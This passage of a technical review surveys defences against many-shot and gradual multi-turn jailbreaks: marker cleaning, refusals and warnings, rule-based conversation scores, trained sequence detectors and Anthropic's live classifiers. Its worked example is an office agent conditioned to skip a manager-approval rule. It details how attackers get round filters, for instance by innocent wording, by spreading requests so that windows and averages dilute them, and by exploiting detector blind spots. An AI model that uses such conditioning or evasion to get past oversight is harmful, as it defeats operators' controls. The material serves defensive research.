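The first disagreement is about whether changing the user and assistant markers weakens the attack. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the markers, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the intercept of the power law but left the slope much the same. The changes seemed to make the attack more effective, perhaps because safety training had not covered those formats. Ackerman and Panickssery found instead that substitute markers weakened the attack and often flattened the slope.

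The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Anil and colleagues tested changed markers only on their insults data and found no change in slope. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same on their own insults dataset, which they built from the same source. Their new result is the flatter slope on harmful questions.

The studies' results still conflict on whether changed markers help or hurt the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because their 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to understand unfamiliar markers. The choice of markers could matter too, because "Question" and "Answer" are much easier to recognise than random labels. If model strength does matter, cleaning will protect the most capable models least. An operator of a leading 2026 model should therefore not expect the near-zero rates in the second column of the first table.

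The other disagreement, about whether fine-tuning flattens the slope, might arise because the later study trained on longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery instead credit the invented markers in their training data, and say that without them the fine-tuned model does not generalise beyond its training set. Training one model on short attacks with invented markers and another on long attacks without them would help separate these explanations.

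The measurement method may also contribute. Anil and colleagues' formula has a separate term for the floor, K, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale. For example, a value that falls from 5 to 2.5 between four and sixteen examples drops by half. If training adds a floor of 3, the value falls from 8 to 5.5, a drop of only 31%. The fitted line would look roughly half as steep even though the exponent had not changed. In that case, the training would have worked by raising the floor, which it did not noticeably do in Anil and colleagues' experiments.

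### Adding refusals or warnings

Anil and colleagues also tested two ways of adding text to the input. The first placed 20 harmful questions before the user's message, each with a refusal that Claude 2.0 had written. The second added a paragraph before the message to warn the model that the question might be a trick, and added a short reminder after the message to reply only if that was consistent with its principles.

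Against attacks with 205 examples, the refusals cut the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while the warnings cut it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks. (The paper's main text says that these figures are for requests about deception, but its appendix describes 256 questions from all the harmful categories. The appendix fits the 61% better, since the same length of attack succeeded 73% of the time on deception alone.)

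Twenty refusals are few against 205 harmful examples, and the researchers considered it impractical to keep adding refusals to match the length of the attack. The warnings don't need to grow with the attack. The second warning also comes after all the harmful examples, right before the model replies, which may be part of why the warnings worked so well. Anil and colleagues did not test the two warnings separately, so it isn't clear whether both are necessary.

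They also did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful. A model that reads a warning about tricks with every message might refuse harmless requests, and a 2% success rate would be worth much less if it did. In the STING experiments on agents, a safety instruction in the system prompt somewhat reduced performance on harmless tasks.

Later research suggests that refusals work much better when they match the attack. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed set of refusals against a jailbreak called Skeleton Key on three small open models. The attack's average success rate fell only from 53.4% to 40.6%, and on Qwen it rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. Four refusals of requests that used the same kind of attack brought the average below 10%.

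Chen and colleagues choose refusals automatically by storing them in a database and retrieving the ones closest to each new message. For two of the three attacks they tested, the search found the right kind of example almost every time when the database held 8 to 16 examples of that attack, even among 50,000 others. They report no loss of performance on coding, mathematics and general-knowledge tests.

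With this approach, defenders can respond to a new attack within hours without retraining the model, but only after someone notices it. The attacks in the tests relied on special templates, rewording or translation, so the results don't show whether four refusals could counteract dozens of harmful examples. Matching would be even harder in a conversation like the office case, where no single message resembles an attack.

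Combining refusals with warnings may not give the benefits of both. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that adding examples made protective system prompts 2.0% more effective on average when the prompts gave the model a safe role, but 6.6% less effective when they gave it a safety task. The paper attributes this to examples reinforcing a role but drawing attention away from instructions. The warnings Anil and colleagues used are mostly instructions, so an operator who adds refusals to them should check that the combination works better than the warnings alone.

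### What cleaning can do for the office agent

Deleting forged markers would not help in the office case, because there are none. The agent's six acknowledgements are real assistant turns, and the software must keep their markers so that the agent can tell what it said earlier. The model receives the same tokens from a real turn as from a perfect forgery, so the results for genuine markers are the better guide to how strongly such turns can condition it. The attacker's difficulty is getting the agent to produce them.

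If the user instead pasted the six cases as a fake chat log, the layer could delete the markers, but the attack might still work. Four insults worked as well with substitute markers as with genuine ones, and the approval rule may be just as easy to break.

Fine-tuning could help with real turns, because half of the attacks in Ackerman and Panickssery's training data had genuine markers. But those attacks showed flagrantly harmful answers and insults, so training on them doesn't teach a model one company's approval rule. The operator would need to write training conversations in which the agent goes along with several unapproved cases and then insists on approval for the real one. The operator can fine-tune an open model this way, but whether a closed one can be trained like this depends on what fine-tuning its developer allows.

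A reminder is easier to add and does not depend on where the examples came from. The layer could restate the approval rule after the seventh message, just before the agent acts. Nobody seems to have tested this against conditioning through an agent's own turns, so the 2% success rate may not apply. To measure how much the reminder disrupts ordinary work, the operator could run it on a sample of ordinary jobs and count how often the agent holds back a record that a manager has already approved.

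If the layer deletes markers, it should delete them from tool results and retrieved records as well as user messages, and it should keep a copy of the original text. Ordinary users have little reason to send a message containing dozens of assistant markers, so the markers are evidence of an attack. Deleting them without a record loses that evidence and makes it harder for later detectors to count question-and-answer pairs.

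## Scoring a conversation with fixed rules

A sanitisation layer that keeps a copy of the original text can also count signs of a conditioning attack in it. The most obvious sign is a run of question-and-answer pairs, which ordinary code can count without a model. Fixed rules are fast, and they are easy to audit because the same conversation always gets the same score and the operator can see which rule produced it. An attacker also can't give instructions to a pattern-matching program, as they might to a detector that is itself a language model.

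### Counting question-and-answer pairs

*Detection Method for Prompt Injection* (Ji, Li and Mao, 2025) describes a rule that uses punctuation to count the question-and-answer pairs in a single input and sets a flag when there are more than three. The flag is one of ten yes/no features that a small neural network combines with the output of a trained text encoder, so it doesn't block anything by itself.

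Lower thresholds caught more attacks but flagged more harmless inputs, so the team chose a threshold of three as a compromise. Adding pair counting and a check for repeated words raised the share of attacks caught on their main test set from 95.64% to 98.59%, while precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell from 98.77% to 98.00%. They don't report the effect of pair counting alone.

Used alone, the rule would flag many honest users, because giving examples is a normal way to tell a model what you want. A support manager might paste in five old questions with approved answers so that new replies match their style. A teacher might paste in a quiz with its answer key. The rule would flag both because it checks only the form of the examples, not what they teach. To account for this, Ji and colleagues trained their classifier on both harmful and harmless samples of each pattern. A higher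 threshold would flag fewer honest users, but it would miss short attacks, and eight examples were enough to make Claude 2.0 rude more than half the time.

The rule misses the office case because each message contains only one past case. Counting pairs across the whole conversation would not fix this. Every exchange between a user and an assistant is a question-and-answer pair, so any conversation would trigger the rule at the fourth exchange.

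Such a rule could still score very well on a badly built test. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) points out that in the public dataset CoSafe, every gradual attack has three user messages and all other conversations have one. Counting user messages therefore gives a perfect AUROC of 1.

### Why averaging hides persistence

A more useful rule counts only the messages that look suspicious. Corll designed one in *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the model and reads every request. Corll wanted to avoid calling a language model for each decision because that would add an estimated 100 to 500 milliseconds and create another target for attackers.

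The proxy checks each user or tool message against text patterns in several weighted categories. Attempts to put the model into another role have a weight of 0.5, and instructions to remember something for later have 0.4. Claims that someone has already given permission and questions about getting round a limit have 0.3 each. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

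The proxy then has to turn the message scores into one score for the conversation. An obvious choice is a weighted average, with later messages counting for more:

average = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here sᵢ is the score of message i and wᵢ is its weight in the average. If every message has the same score s, the numerator is s × (w₁ + … + wₙ), the sum of the weights cancels, and the average equals s. For example, if every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after four messages and still 0.5 after twenty. More generally, the average can't exceed the highest message score. If the proxy blocks at 0.7 and no message reaches 0.7, the average will never trigger a block, however long the attack continues.

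Corll tried this average on nine handwritten attacks. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, even though every user message in them matched a pattern.

A lower threshold would partly fix the problem. With equal weights, four matches out of four at 0.5 average 0.5 and one match out of four averages 0.125, so a threshold of 0.4 would separate the two cases. That threshold would still miss persistent attacks in the categories with a weight of 0.3.

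### The formula

Corll replaces the average with a sum:

score = highest message score
+ 0.45 × share of messages that match any category
+ 0.15 × number of categories beyond the first
+ 0.2 if the scores are escalating
+ 0.7 if the user keeps repeating a message

The proxy starts scoring once the conversation has two user messages. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the request if the score is 0.7 or higher. Four messages that all match the role category now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the proxy blocks the request. If only the last of four messages matches, in a category with a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.41 and the request passes.

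The escalation bonus applies when the scores of the last three or more messages strictly increase. The repetition bonus draws on Yang and colleagues' claim that many turns are roughly equivalent to many tries. The proxy compares each user message with the next by dividing the number of three-word sequences they share by the total number found in either message. It adds the bonus when three consecutive comparisons exceed 0.5, ignoring messages of fewer than 20 tokens.

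Corll describes the repetition bonus as close to the threshold, but the bonus is 0.7, exactly the threshold, so repetition alone is enough for a block. Two 22-word requests that differ only in a one-word client name in the middle share 17 of their 23 distinct three-word sequences, or 74%. An office employee who sends four such requests in a row would trigger a block without matching any suspicious pattern.

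### The office agent's score

Suppose that some of the attacker's six messages in the office case match the permission category, which has a weight of 0.3, and that neither bonus applies.

| Messages that match | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 0.3 + 0.667 × 0.45 = 0.60 | Pass |
| 5 of 6 | 0.3 + 0.833 × 0.45 = 0.675 | Pass |
| 6 of 6 | 0.3 + 1 × 0.45 = 0.75 | Block |
| 6 of 7, after a routine final request | 0.3 + 0.857 × 0.45 = 0.686 | Pass |

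The last row shows a problem with using a share. The innocently worded seventh message lowers the score below the threshold. A proxy that scores each request as it arrives would avoid this if the first two messages both matched, because it would have blocked the second message when the score reached 0.75. But if the opening message is harmless, the score doesn't reach 0.7 until the next eight have all matched.

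The formula also gives two matches out of two the same score as twenty out of twenty. Corll has fixed the low ceiling of the average, but the score still doesn't grow with the length of the attack.

### Running totals and trends

A true running total does grow. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a standard method called the cumulative sum, in which the total after turn t is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Λₜ is the log odds of that turn's risk score, and κ is the average log odds in harmless conversations. The detector raises an alarm when G reaches a set level. If each of the six office cases exceeded κ by 0.5 and the alarm level were 2.5, the alarm would come at the fifth case. A neutral message in between would leave the total roughly where it was instead of diluting it. (The same kind of total can track changes in a model's hidden states.)

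Scores in harmless conversations fluctuate around the baseline κ, and the total can't fall below zero, so chance alone will sometimes push the total to the alarm level in a long conversation. Setting κ slightly above the harmless average reduces these false alarms but delays detection.

*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) shows that keeping a running total of suspicion scores can cause many false alarms. A trained classifier scored each message in 14 gradual attacks and 30 harmless conversations, all written by a language model. A rule based on accumulated suspicion flagged 97% of the harmless conversations, because their messages scored just below the threshold for flagging a single message. A rule that looked for rising scores flagged all 14 attacks and only 6.7% of the harmless conversations.

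Jin chose that rule's thresholds on the same 44 conversations. In a later test on separate conversations, recalibrated rules that included the trend caught all 35 attacks and flagged two of 25 harmless conversations. These sets are small and synthetic. When Jin ran the trend rule live on the original 14 attacks, it fired before the final harmful request in only six.

A trend rule suits attacks that escalate, but the six office cases are about equally suspicious, so their scores would stay flat, much like those of Jin's harmless conversations.

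Adding more signals doesn't guarantee a better score. Mishra and colleagues tried a fixed weighted sum of three signals: how far the conversation had drifted from its opening subject, how much sensitive information had built up, and whether refusals were becoming rarer. Its AUROC was about 0.60, not far above guessing, on attacks that a language model had paraphrased.

### Testing on 10,654 conversations

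Corll could not find a public set of multi-turn injection attacks and built one from WildJailbreak, a large collection of adversarial prompts. Corll extracted 5,529 sentences in four of the rules' categories and assembled 579 conversations from them. Of these, 179 repeated one category, 300 combined several, and 100 started harmlessly and then escalated. The nine handwritten attacks brought the total to 588.

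Of the 10,066 harmless conversations, 10,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Another 60 each contained a single attack sentence among harmless messages, and Corll wrote the other six by hand.

The formula caught 534 of the 588 attacks, or 90.8%, and flagged 121 of the harmless conversations, or 1.20%. Of the 54 attacks it missed, 39 used one low-weight category and did not match on every turn. The other 15 were escalating conversations whose harmless openings lowered the score. All the false alarms came from WildChat, and many involved role-play, questions about what AI can do, or fiction with authority figures.

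The 90.8% mainly shows that the formula adds up matches as intended. Corll sorted the attack sentences into the same categories that the patterns look for, so the test gives little evidence of how often the patterns would recognise an attack someone else wrote. The test also did not require any of the conversations to work against a model.

Varying the factor of 0.45 also shows how artificial the attacks are. Raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted the catch rate from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-alarm rate rose by only 0.08 percentage points. At 0.400, a conversation in which every message matches a category with a weight of 0.3 scores exactly 0.7. About 73 of the 588 attacks evidently had that score and crossed the threshold together. Attacks by many different people would vary more, so an operator shouldn't expect a similar jump.

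The final test may also not have been fully independent. Corll reports choosing the factor on separate validation data, but the chart of that search lists the same 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations as the final test, and the results at 0.45 are identical. If the two sets were the same, the published figures somewhat overstate performance. Overlap of this kind is easy to miss. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, a later paper on a trained detector for the same proxy, Corll (2026) found 18.6% contamination between the training and evaluation data of an earlier baseline.

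The false-alarm rate may also be too low. The WildChat sample includes only conversations with at least three user messages, all marked non-toxic. One match with a weight of 0.5 scores 0.65 in a conversation with three user messages but 0.725 in one with two. A live proxy could therefore block a user at the second message for opening with a role-play request, even though the same conversation would pass once it was longer. The test would not have counted that block unless it replayed each conversation message by message.

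The 60 conversations that each contained one attack sentence produced no false alarms, but the scoring formula almost guarantees that result. A single match with a weight of 0.5 in a four-message conversation scores only 0.61. Calling these conversations harmless is also debatable, since one sentence can be enough for an attack. Corll's design leaves such cases to a separate check on individual messages.

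### When attacks are rare

In Corll's test, 81.5% of the flags were correct. But attacks made up 5.5% of the conversations, far more than most operators would see.

If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 conversations contain 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless conversations. At the measured rates, the formula catches about 91 attacks (100 × 0.908) and raises about 1,199 false alarms (99,900 × 0.0120). Only about 7% of its flags (91 of 1,290) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, less than a tenth of the measured rate.

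Trained detectors have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates how the precision of two trained injection detectors changes as attacks become rarer. With nine harmless inputs per attack, precision was 89.3% for one and 81.3% for the other. With 999 harmless inputs per attack, it fell to 7.0% and 3.8%.

A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 on traffic in which 2% of cases were attacks. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult.

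Corll's 1.20% false positive rate comes from general chatbot conversations, and the rate might be much higher for the office agent. The agent's approval rule gives honest employees good reason to write that a manager has approved a request. If the permission patterns match that wording, two such messages in a row score 0.75 and the proxy blocks an employee for following the rule. The attacker's six cases, in which nobody gave approval, might not match any of the patterns.

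At these rates, the score is a poor reason to block anyone automatically. It could still be used to choose which conversations to check more closely. Asking the manager to confirm 1,290 requests directly is tedious, but it does less damage than turning away 1,199 harmless users.

### Attacks in innocent language

Corll acknowledges that rewording can defeat text patterns. In Jin's comparison, a list of attack verbs and forbidden subjects, with some allowance for disguised spelling, caught only 18% of 61 malicious requests. That list was a simple baseline, and a better one would catch more, but the operator would have to keep updating it as attackers changed their wording.

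Patterns can also match text that only quotes or discusses an attack. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll replaced patterns with a trained classifier for the first check on each message and kept the multi-turn score as a later layer. The classifier still misclassified quotes and discussions of attacks as attacks. An employee who forwards a suspicious email to the security team could set off either layer.

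Corll also ran the formula on two sets of attacks that contain no typical injection phrases: SafeMTData, whose attacks escalate gradually, as Crescendo does, and a set of social engineering attempts. It caught 0% of the attacks in both sets. Corll left these results out of the headline figures because the method was never meant to detect such attacks, but they may be the paper's most relevant results for an operator worried about gradual conditioning. The office user writes in ordinary business language, so the assumption that four or six of the messages would match was generous.

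Fixed rules can do better on SafeMTData if they are also applied to the model's replies. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 52 text matchers to establish 15 kinds of fact about a conversation, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim or the reply contains step-by-step detail. Ten rules then forbid certain combinations of these facts. One applies when a user states a harmful aim, asks the model to continue in the next turn, and receives substantive help. Every rule requires evidence from the reply, so a suspicious request that the model refuses does not raise an alarm.

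On SafeMTData, this system caught 90.7% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. On the English version of another benchmark, SafeDialBench, it caught 96.9% but flagged 10.7% of harmless conversations. Four of the ten rules look at a single exchange, and the published counts imply that they alone caught about 80% of the SafeMTData attacks. The six rules that link neighbouring turns caught another 184 attacks and added only five false alarms. Most of the improvement over Corll's 0% therefore came from better evidence within each exchange.

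When attacks are rare, this system's flags are even less reliable. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would mean that only about 2.5% of its flags were correct. The tests also used existing benchmarks and did not include attackers who had studied the rules in order to evade them.

SpecGuard can hold back each reply until it has checked the rules, but without changes it would probably miss the office attack, because its matchers look for harmful aims and sending a client record is normal work. An operator could add one fact for when the user has described a record going out without approval, and another for when the agent has accepted this as correct. A rule that required both facts in two consecutive turns could make approval mandatory after the second case, five messages before the real request. The matchers would have to recognise many ways of describing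 a missing approval, and SpecGuard would have to hold back tool calls as well as replies.

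## Classifiers that read the conversation as a sequence

Fixed rules require someone to decide in advance which phrases are suspicious and how to combine them. A trained classifier can learn both from labelled conversations. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that updates a compact memory after every turn, so it never has to reread the transcript. All four authors work at Highflame, a security company that is building products around the detector.

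### A memory that changes with each turn

A small language model first turns the new message into a vector of 1,024 numbers, giving more weight to words that its training linked to attacks. A recurrent network then uses this vector to update its state, a longer list of numbers that summarises the conversation so far. A final classifier takes the updated state and the message's vector and produces a risk score between 0 and 1.

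The network updates its state with the equation

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old state, h̃ₜ is a proposed new state based on the latest message, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists number by number. The update gate, zₜ, contains values between 0 and 1 that set how far each number in the state moves from its old value (at 0) to its proposed value (at 1). For example, if the old value is 0.2, the proposed value is 0.8 and the gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

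The network recomputes the gate at each turn from the message and the old state. It can therefore learn to keep a record of something suspicious from five turns earlier when the new message is only a "thank you", which an average with fixed weights can't do, but it isn't guaranteed to learn this. If a gate stayed at 0.2, about 26% of the old value would remain after six turns and about 1% after 20.

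The classifier also receives the current message directly, because the state changes gradually. One blatant request after a long harmless conversation might barely change the state, but the request's own vector would still stand out. On a benchmark of single requests with no history, DeepContext caught every harmful request, and 95% of the requests it flagged were harmful.

The paper includes two sample conversations with a score after each message. In one, a Crescendo attack, the score stayed below 0.15 for the first three user messages. It rose to 0.42 after the assistant's third reply, evidently because of the assistant's own text, and to 0.86 at the fourth user message, which the system blocked. In the other, the system blocked a user at a score of 0.54 for asking the assistant who it thought they were. The user then claimed to be an administrator, so the block was well timed, but an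 honest user could have asked the same question.

### Results against other detectors

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. Roughly 170,000 of the conversations come from the public collections they list. The full set is private, so outsiders can't retrain the detector or check the rest of the data for overlap with the test.

The test contained 210 attacks from six collections and 800 harmless conversations from four. The headline measure is F1, which combines precision with the catch rate:

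F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

F1 is high only when precision and catch rate are both high. DeepContext had a precision of 0.86 and a catch rate of 0.83, for an F1 of 0.84. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, so those in this table are estimated from its other figures.

| Detector | Catch rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%, approximate) | F1 | Average turn of detection |
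|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83 | 3.5 | 0.84 | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60 | 5.0 | 0.67 | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 5.03 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42 | 5.9 | 0.51 | 6.09 |
| Qwen3Guard | 36 | 1.8 | 0.51 | 3.12 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 8.00 |

DeepContext caught far more attacks than IBM's safety model Granite Guardian, at a similar false-alarm rate. However, attacks made up 21% of this test, and DeepContext's F1 would fall below 0.05 if only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack.

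Qwen3Guard has the earliest average turn of detection, but it missed almost two-thirds of the attacks and probably caught mainly the obvious ones. An average of 4.24 also does not show how often the alarm came before the harmful reply.

DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a modest GPU and 474 on a CPU. Its speed advantage over Granite Guardian is uncertain because the paper gives that model's time as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another.

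The test also favoured DeepContext in some ways. A third of the attacks came from two collections that had supplied other conversations for its training. The attacks were also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns against four, so a detector could score better just by using length as a signal. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report results for the same encoder without the recurrent network, so the gap could come from better training data as much as from memory of earlier turns.

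### Testing the value of sequence

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), from another security company, Zscaler, includes a comparison that isolates the part of the detector that reads the sequence. The detector also turns each message into a vector, but it uses attention instead of a recurrent network. It compares all the turns with one another and can look back at individual words. The researchers tested versions of it on 5,856 attacks and 8,182 harmless conversations.

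| Version | Catch rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the turn vectors | 75.6 | 4.6 |
| Attention between turns | 90.8 | 5.1 |
| Attention between turns and to individual words | 92.1 | 2.8 |

All three versions use the same kind of encoder. Modelling how the turns relate caught another 15% of attacks, and giving the detector the words nearly halved the false alarms. Averaging across turns weakens a learned detector much as it weakened Corll's hand-written scores, because the other turns obscure the few that signal an attack.

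Hu and colleagues tested the detector only on finished conversations, so they did not measure how early it could raise an alarm. Many of the test conversations came from the same public collections as the training data, although the team removed duplicates and close matches.

### Giving the transcript to a language model

Instead of using a special architecture, an operator could ask a language model whether the conversation looks like an attack. In the Zscaler test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of attacks this way and flagged 5.8% of harmless conversations. Both rates are worse than the trained detector's, but Claude was not trained on those collections, and an operator could change what it flags by editing a prompt.

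A model that rereads the transcript after every exchange repeats much of its computation. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, the model processes 200 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n exchanges. For 20 exchanges that is 42,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 for a recurrent detector, which reads each message once. Saving the intermediate computation between turns avoids much of the repeated work, but the model still has to keep the whole conversation available.

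*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) reduces computation by compressing the conversation before a safety model reads it. The method drops the assistant's replies and combines the user's messages into a single list. Kim fine-tuned three safety models on such lists and tested them on SafeDialBench. The fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, given lists with a hyphen before each message, caught 93.8% of attacks while reading an average of 173 tokens instead of 3,231. A version of Qwen3Guard trained on full conversations caught 54.9%.

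That result is an exception. Kim tried three list formats on three models, and the other eight combinations all did worse than the same model trained on full conversations. Numbering the messages instead of marking them with hyphens cut Qwen3Guard's catch rate to 33.6%. The highest catch rate, 99.0%, came from NVIDIA's Nemotron reading full conversations. Kim reports no false-alarm rates for this benchmark, so the best figures might come from models that flag too many harmless conversations. An operator could still try compression, but would have to test the exact combination of model and format.

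Discarding replies also removes evidence, since the harmful detail in a Crescendo attack can appear only in the replies. Kim acknowledges that the method may miss when a model starts to comply.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the protected model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reason about the conversation before it answers. The model begins each turn by listing signs of manipulation from a set of eleven, such as gradual escalation or presenting a harmful request as routine. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, and scores each for plausibility. It uses these to derive a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers normally (1 or 2), gives limited help (3) or declines (4 or 5).

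This training cut the average success rate of seven kinds of multi-turn attack from 74.9% to 14.5%. The best competing defence, another reasoning method called STAIR, cut it to 31.4%. The two attack methods absent from the training data succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training worked about as well on Qwen3-8B.

The innocent reading seems to help the model avoid needless refusals. The TRACE model fully complied with 93.3% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, about the same as the original Llama, while STAIR fully complied with 53.1%. But those tests used single requests, and a long harmless conversation gives a detector more chances to wrongly flag it. The model hardly ever listed signs of manipulation in ordinary multi-turn conversations, but those conversations avoided sensitive subjects.

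TRACE writes an average of 251 extra tokens on a harmless turn and 521 on a turn in an attack. At 100 tokens per second, a harmless turn would take about two and a half seconds longer. During attacks, the share of turns with at least one listed sign rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh. Some of that rise may be because later messages are more openly harmful.

Conditioning attacks are particularly difficult for this design to handle because the model doing the reasoning has read the examples meant to change its behaviour. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the format could try to manipulate the reasoning itself. Using a separate detector avoids relying on the targeted model to detect the attack, but an attacker can still try to mislead the detector.

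### A system on live traffic

The detectors described so far have been evaluated only on test collections. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, from which Anthropic generates training examples.

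Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless-looking text or by having the model answer in code words, so that neither the input nor the output looked harmful alone. The replacement reads the two together, assessing the prompt first and then scoring the reply in context as the model writes it. In paid attack campaigns, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design and two in 226,000 against the replacement. The rate fell by about half, but the replacement's rate is based on only two findings.

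Using one large classifier to read both sides of the conversation took 50% more compute than the earlier design, so the team split the work into two stages. A probe on the protected model's hidden states checks all traffic, which adds almost no compute because the model has already computed those states. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there only triggers the second check.

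The resulting design uses 3.5% of the computation of the earlier one. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run a model, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

In a shadow deployment in December 2025, where the classifier scored real queries without affecting the replies, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. DeepContext's rate was about 70 times as high, but weapons are a narrow subject that seldom comes up in ordinary conversation. A detector for a company's approval rule has to work on conversations in which almost everyone discusses sending records.

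When set to block, the system acts during the reply, and one flag stops everything after it. The probe smooths its score across tokens with a moving average so that isolated words don't trigger it. This works like DeepContext's update gate held at a fixed value. An agent's tool call is also text the model writes, so a similar classifier could stop an email before it is sent, provided the software waits for the final score before running the tool.

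Scoring a reply as it develops raises a training problem common to all early-warning detectors. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange and a harmless one can open identically. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty and still learn to raise its score later if the exchange turns harmful.

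Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system in about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. An automated attack has since succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, and *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) concludes that operators also need to monitor patterns across many requests.

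The published tests do not cover the longest conditioning attacks. The team compared classifiers on a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreaks and cut every context to 20,000 tokens, but Anil and colleagues' longest attacks ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging.

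### What a sliding window loses

Many detectors limit computation by reading only the most recent part of a conversation, called a sliding window. As each new message enters the window, the oldest one drops out.

Suppose a detector for the office agent reads the last five user messages. When the real request arrives as the seventh message, the window holds that request and cases three to six, which may be enough to detect the attack. But if four routine requests come between the sixth case and the real request, the window holds none of the cases. All six are still in the agent's context, so they can still influence its decision even though the detector no longer reads them.

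The measured loss from using a window is smaller than this example suggests. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models either the full conversation or its last five turns. Three models did better with the window, and the fourth did equally well with both. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.42 with the full conversation to 0.51 with the window, probably because a long harmless opening had diluted the signs of an attack.

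In the Zscaler test, Llama 3.3 70B caught 36.2% of attacks when it read the last four turns, and 37.0% when it read the whole conversation from three angles and took a majority vote. Its false-alarm rates were 3.4% and 3.2%, respectively. The model seems to have been bad at classifying these conversations with either method, so its low detection rate on four turns is not strong evidence against windows.

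Wei and colleagues found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that successful attacks also tend to depend most on their latest messages. A classifier that reads only a window of recent messages is most likely to fail when the examples come early and the request comes much later, and public test sets may contain few such conversations.

More elaborate detectors also have limits. Hu and colleagues' detector keeps the latest 24 turns and cuts each to 256 tokens, fewer than 200 English words, so it would miss most of a long chat log pasted into one turn. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard for long replies that scores one window at the beginning and another at the end, because an attacker could hide harmful text from either one alone. Together the windows cover about twice the 2,048-token length the guard was trained on, so the guard would miss the middle of a much longer text.

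The operator can use a short window, which takes less compute, and still keep a record of what has left it. A detector that runs after every message will have processed each of the six cases while it was in the window. If the software stores the highest score so far, or a count of the cases, four routine requests can't erase that record. The software should keep the record for as long as the cases remain in the agent's context. However, one false alarm would then also count against an honest user for the rest of the conversation.

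### Training a detector for the approval rule

Nobody has tested these detectors on a case like the office agent, and as released they would probably miss it. A recurrent network can only accumulate what the encoder passes on. DeepContext's encoder was trained on jailbreaks and injected instructions, so it may encode a polite message about a client record as ordinary. Constitutional Classifiers++ would not flag the conversation, because the conversation has nothing to do with weapons.

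The operator would need training conversations about the rule itself, and a useful way to write them is in pairs, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes. Every kind of harmful request in its training data has a harmless counterpart with the same subject and vocabulary, so the classifier can't succeed by spotting alarming words. For the office agent, one conversation might contain six cases in which a colleague sent a record without approval, and its counterpart might contain six in which the manager had approved. Other pairs should differ in the user's purpose. An auditor may list unapproved transfers to report them, while an attacker presents them as good practice.

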